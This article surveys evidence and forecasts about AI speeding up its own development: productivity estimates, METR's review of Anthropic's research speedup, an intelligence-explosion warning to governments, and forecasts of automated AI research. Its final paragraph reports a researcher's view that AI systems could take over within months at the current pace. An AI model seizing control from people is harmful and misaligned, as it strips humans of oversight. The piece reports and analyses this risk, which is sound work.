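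The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was hard to detect. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is $4^{1/16} = 1.09$, or 9% per point. The loop would then have about 60% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. But they also think the benefit per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

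The conclusion is sensitive to the numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and each implies a different threshold if the rest of the calculation stays the same:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training of the largest models) | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (the whole training process) | 13% |
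| 10 times (the whole process, a 2026 estimate) | 7% |

If the last estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point is already enough. But research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

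The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and says better data or a breakthrough could prove him wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller gap, since the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong. But the gap grows if AI helps researchers less than Anthropic's staff think. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Using those figures in the same formula, the loop would have to be 3.6 to 7.3 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range. Much of the disagreement could therefore stem from different estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

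### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. A month later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The two statements are compatible, because AI can speed up its own development without doubling the pace.

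Anthropic invited METR to examine its claim and gave it 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Luisa Rodriguez describes the result in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of its own AI and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation.

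This is much stronger evidence of feedback than any of the published searches, because it concerns the development of leading models. It is less clear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, but the true figure could be well below or above two. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

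Compounding also requires the pace of progress to keep increasing, so doubling it once isn't enough. Rodriguez writes that the line through Anthropic's internal test scores suddenly became about twice as steep around October 2025. If the line then stayed straight, progress sped up once and continued at the new pace. Mowshowitz reports that the estimated speedup rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times when newer internal models were included. That may be a sign of compounding, but the increase is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

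METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. This finding matters most for compounding, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from the public report. Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

### From thousands of researchers to millions

On 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and many others warned governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, which they define as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, they note that only thousands of people now work to develop the most advanced AI. Because many copies of an AI system can run at once, automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more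 people. Those systems would then help build better successors.

The paper argues from "preliminary evidence" that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos*, the paper describes the evidence as mixed and sometimes indirect, and doesn't claim that an explosion is inevitable or has already happened.

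A rough calculation suggests that fixed compute would greatly limit the gains from a larger workforce. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research effort and experiments for the rest, in line with an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. In a standard economic model, a workforce 1,000 times larger with the same compute for experiments then multiplies research effort by $1000^{1/3}$, or 10. With $\lambda = 0.9$, progress becomes about 8 times as fast, so two years of progress take three months. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they take more than seven months.

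Such a jump could meet the paper's definition even if growth slowed afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues instead use "intelligence explosion" to mean that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Evidence against unlimited acceleration is therefore only weak evidence against a burst large enough to be dangerous.

The paper also recommends that AI companies report how they divide their research spending and how fast their systems are improving, which are among the numbers Cunningham and colleagues lack. In January, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had warned in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence was not enough to forecast automated AI research, and that nearly all of it came from patchy, voluntary disclosures.

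### What the forecasts assume

In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Such automation would not guarantee acceleration, because if $\varphi + \lambda$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last even in a fully automated laboratory.

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines the growth of computing power with better algorithms. Experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%.

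Estimates of what full automation would do vary far more. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews with AI researchers that suggested a pace 2 to 20 times as fast. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, thought capabilities could increase a thousandfold within one year. His scenario assumes that AI systems can do research as well as the best human scientists and that companies can run thousands or millions of copies of them.

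METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published in November, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, if nobody acts to slow development. He also warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the date considerably.

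AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had long expected a fairly gradual take-off, according to Semafor. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months if the current pace continues. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, and his forecast would no longer apply if they did.
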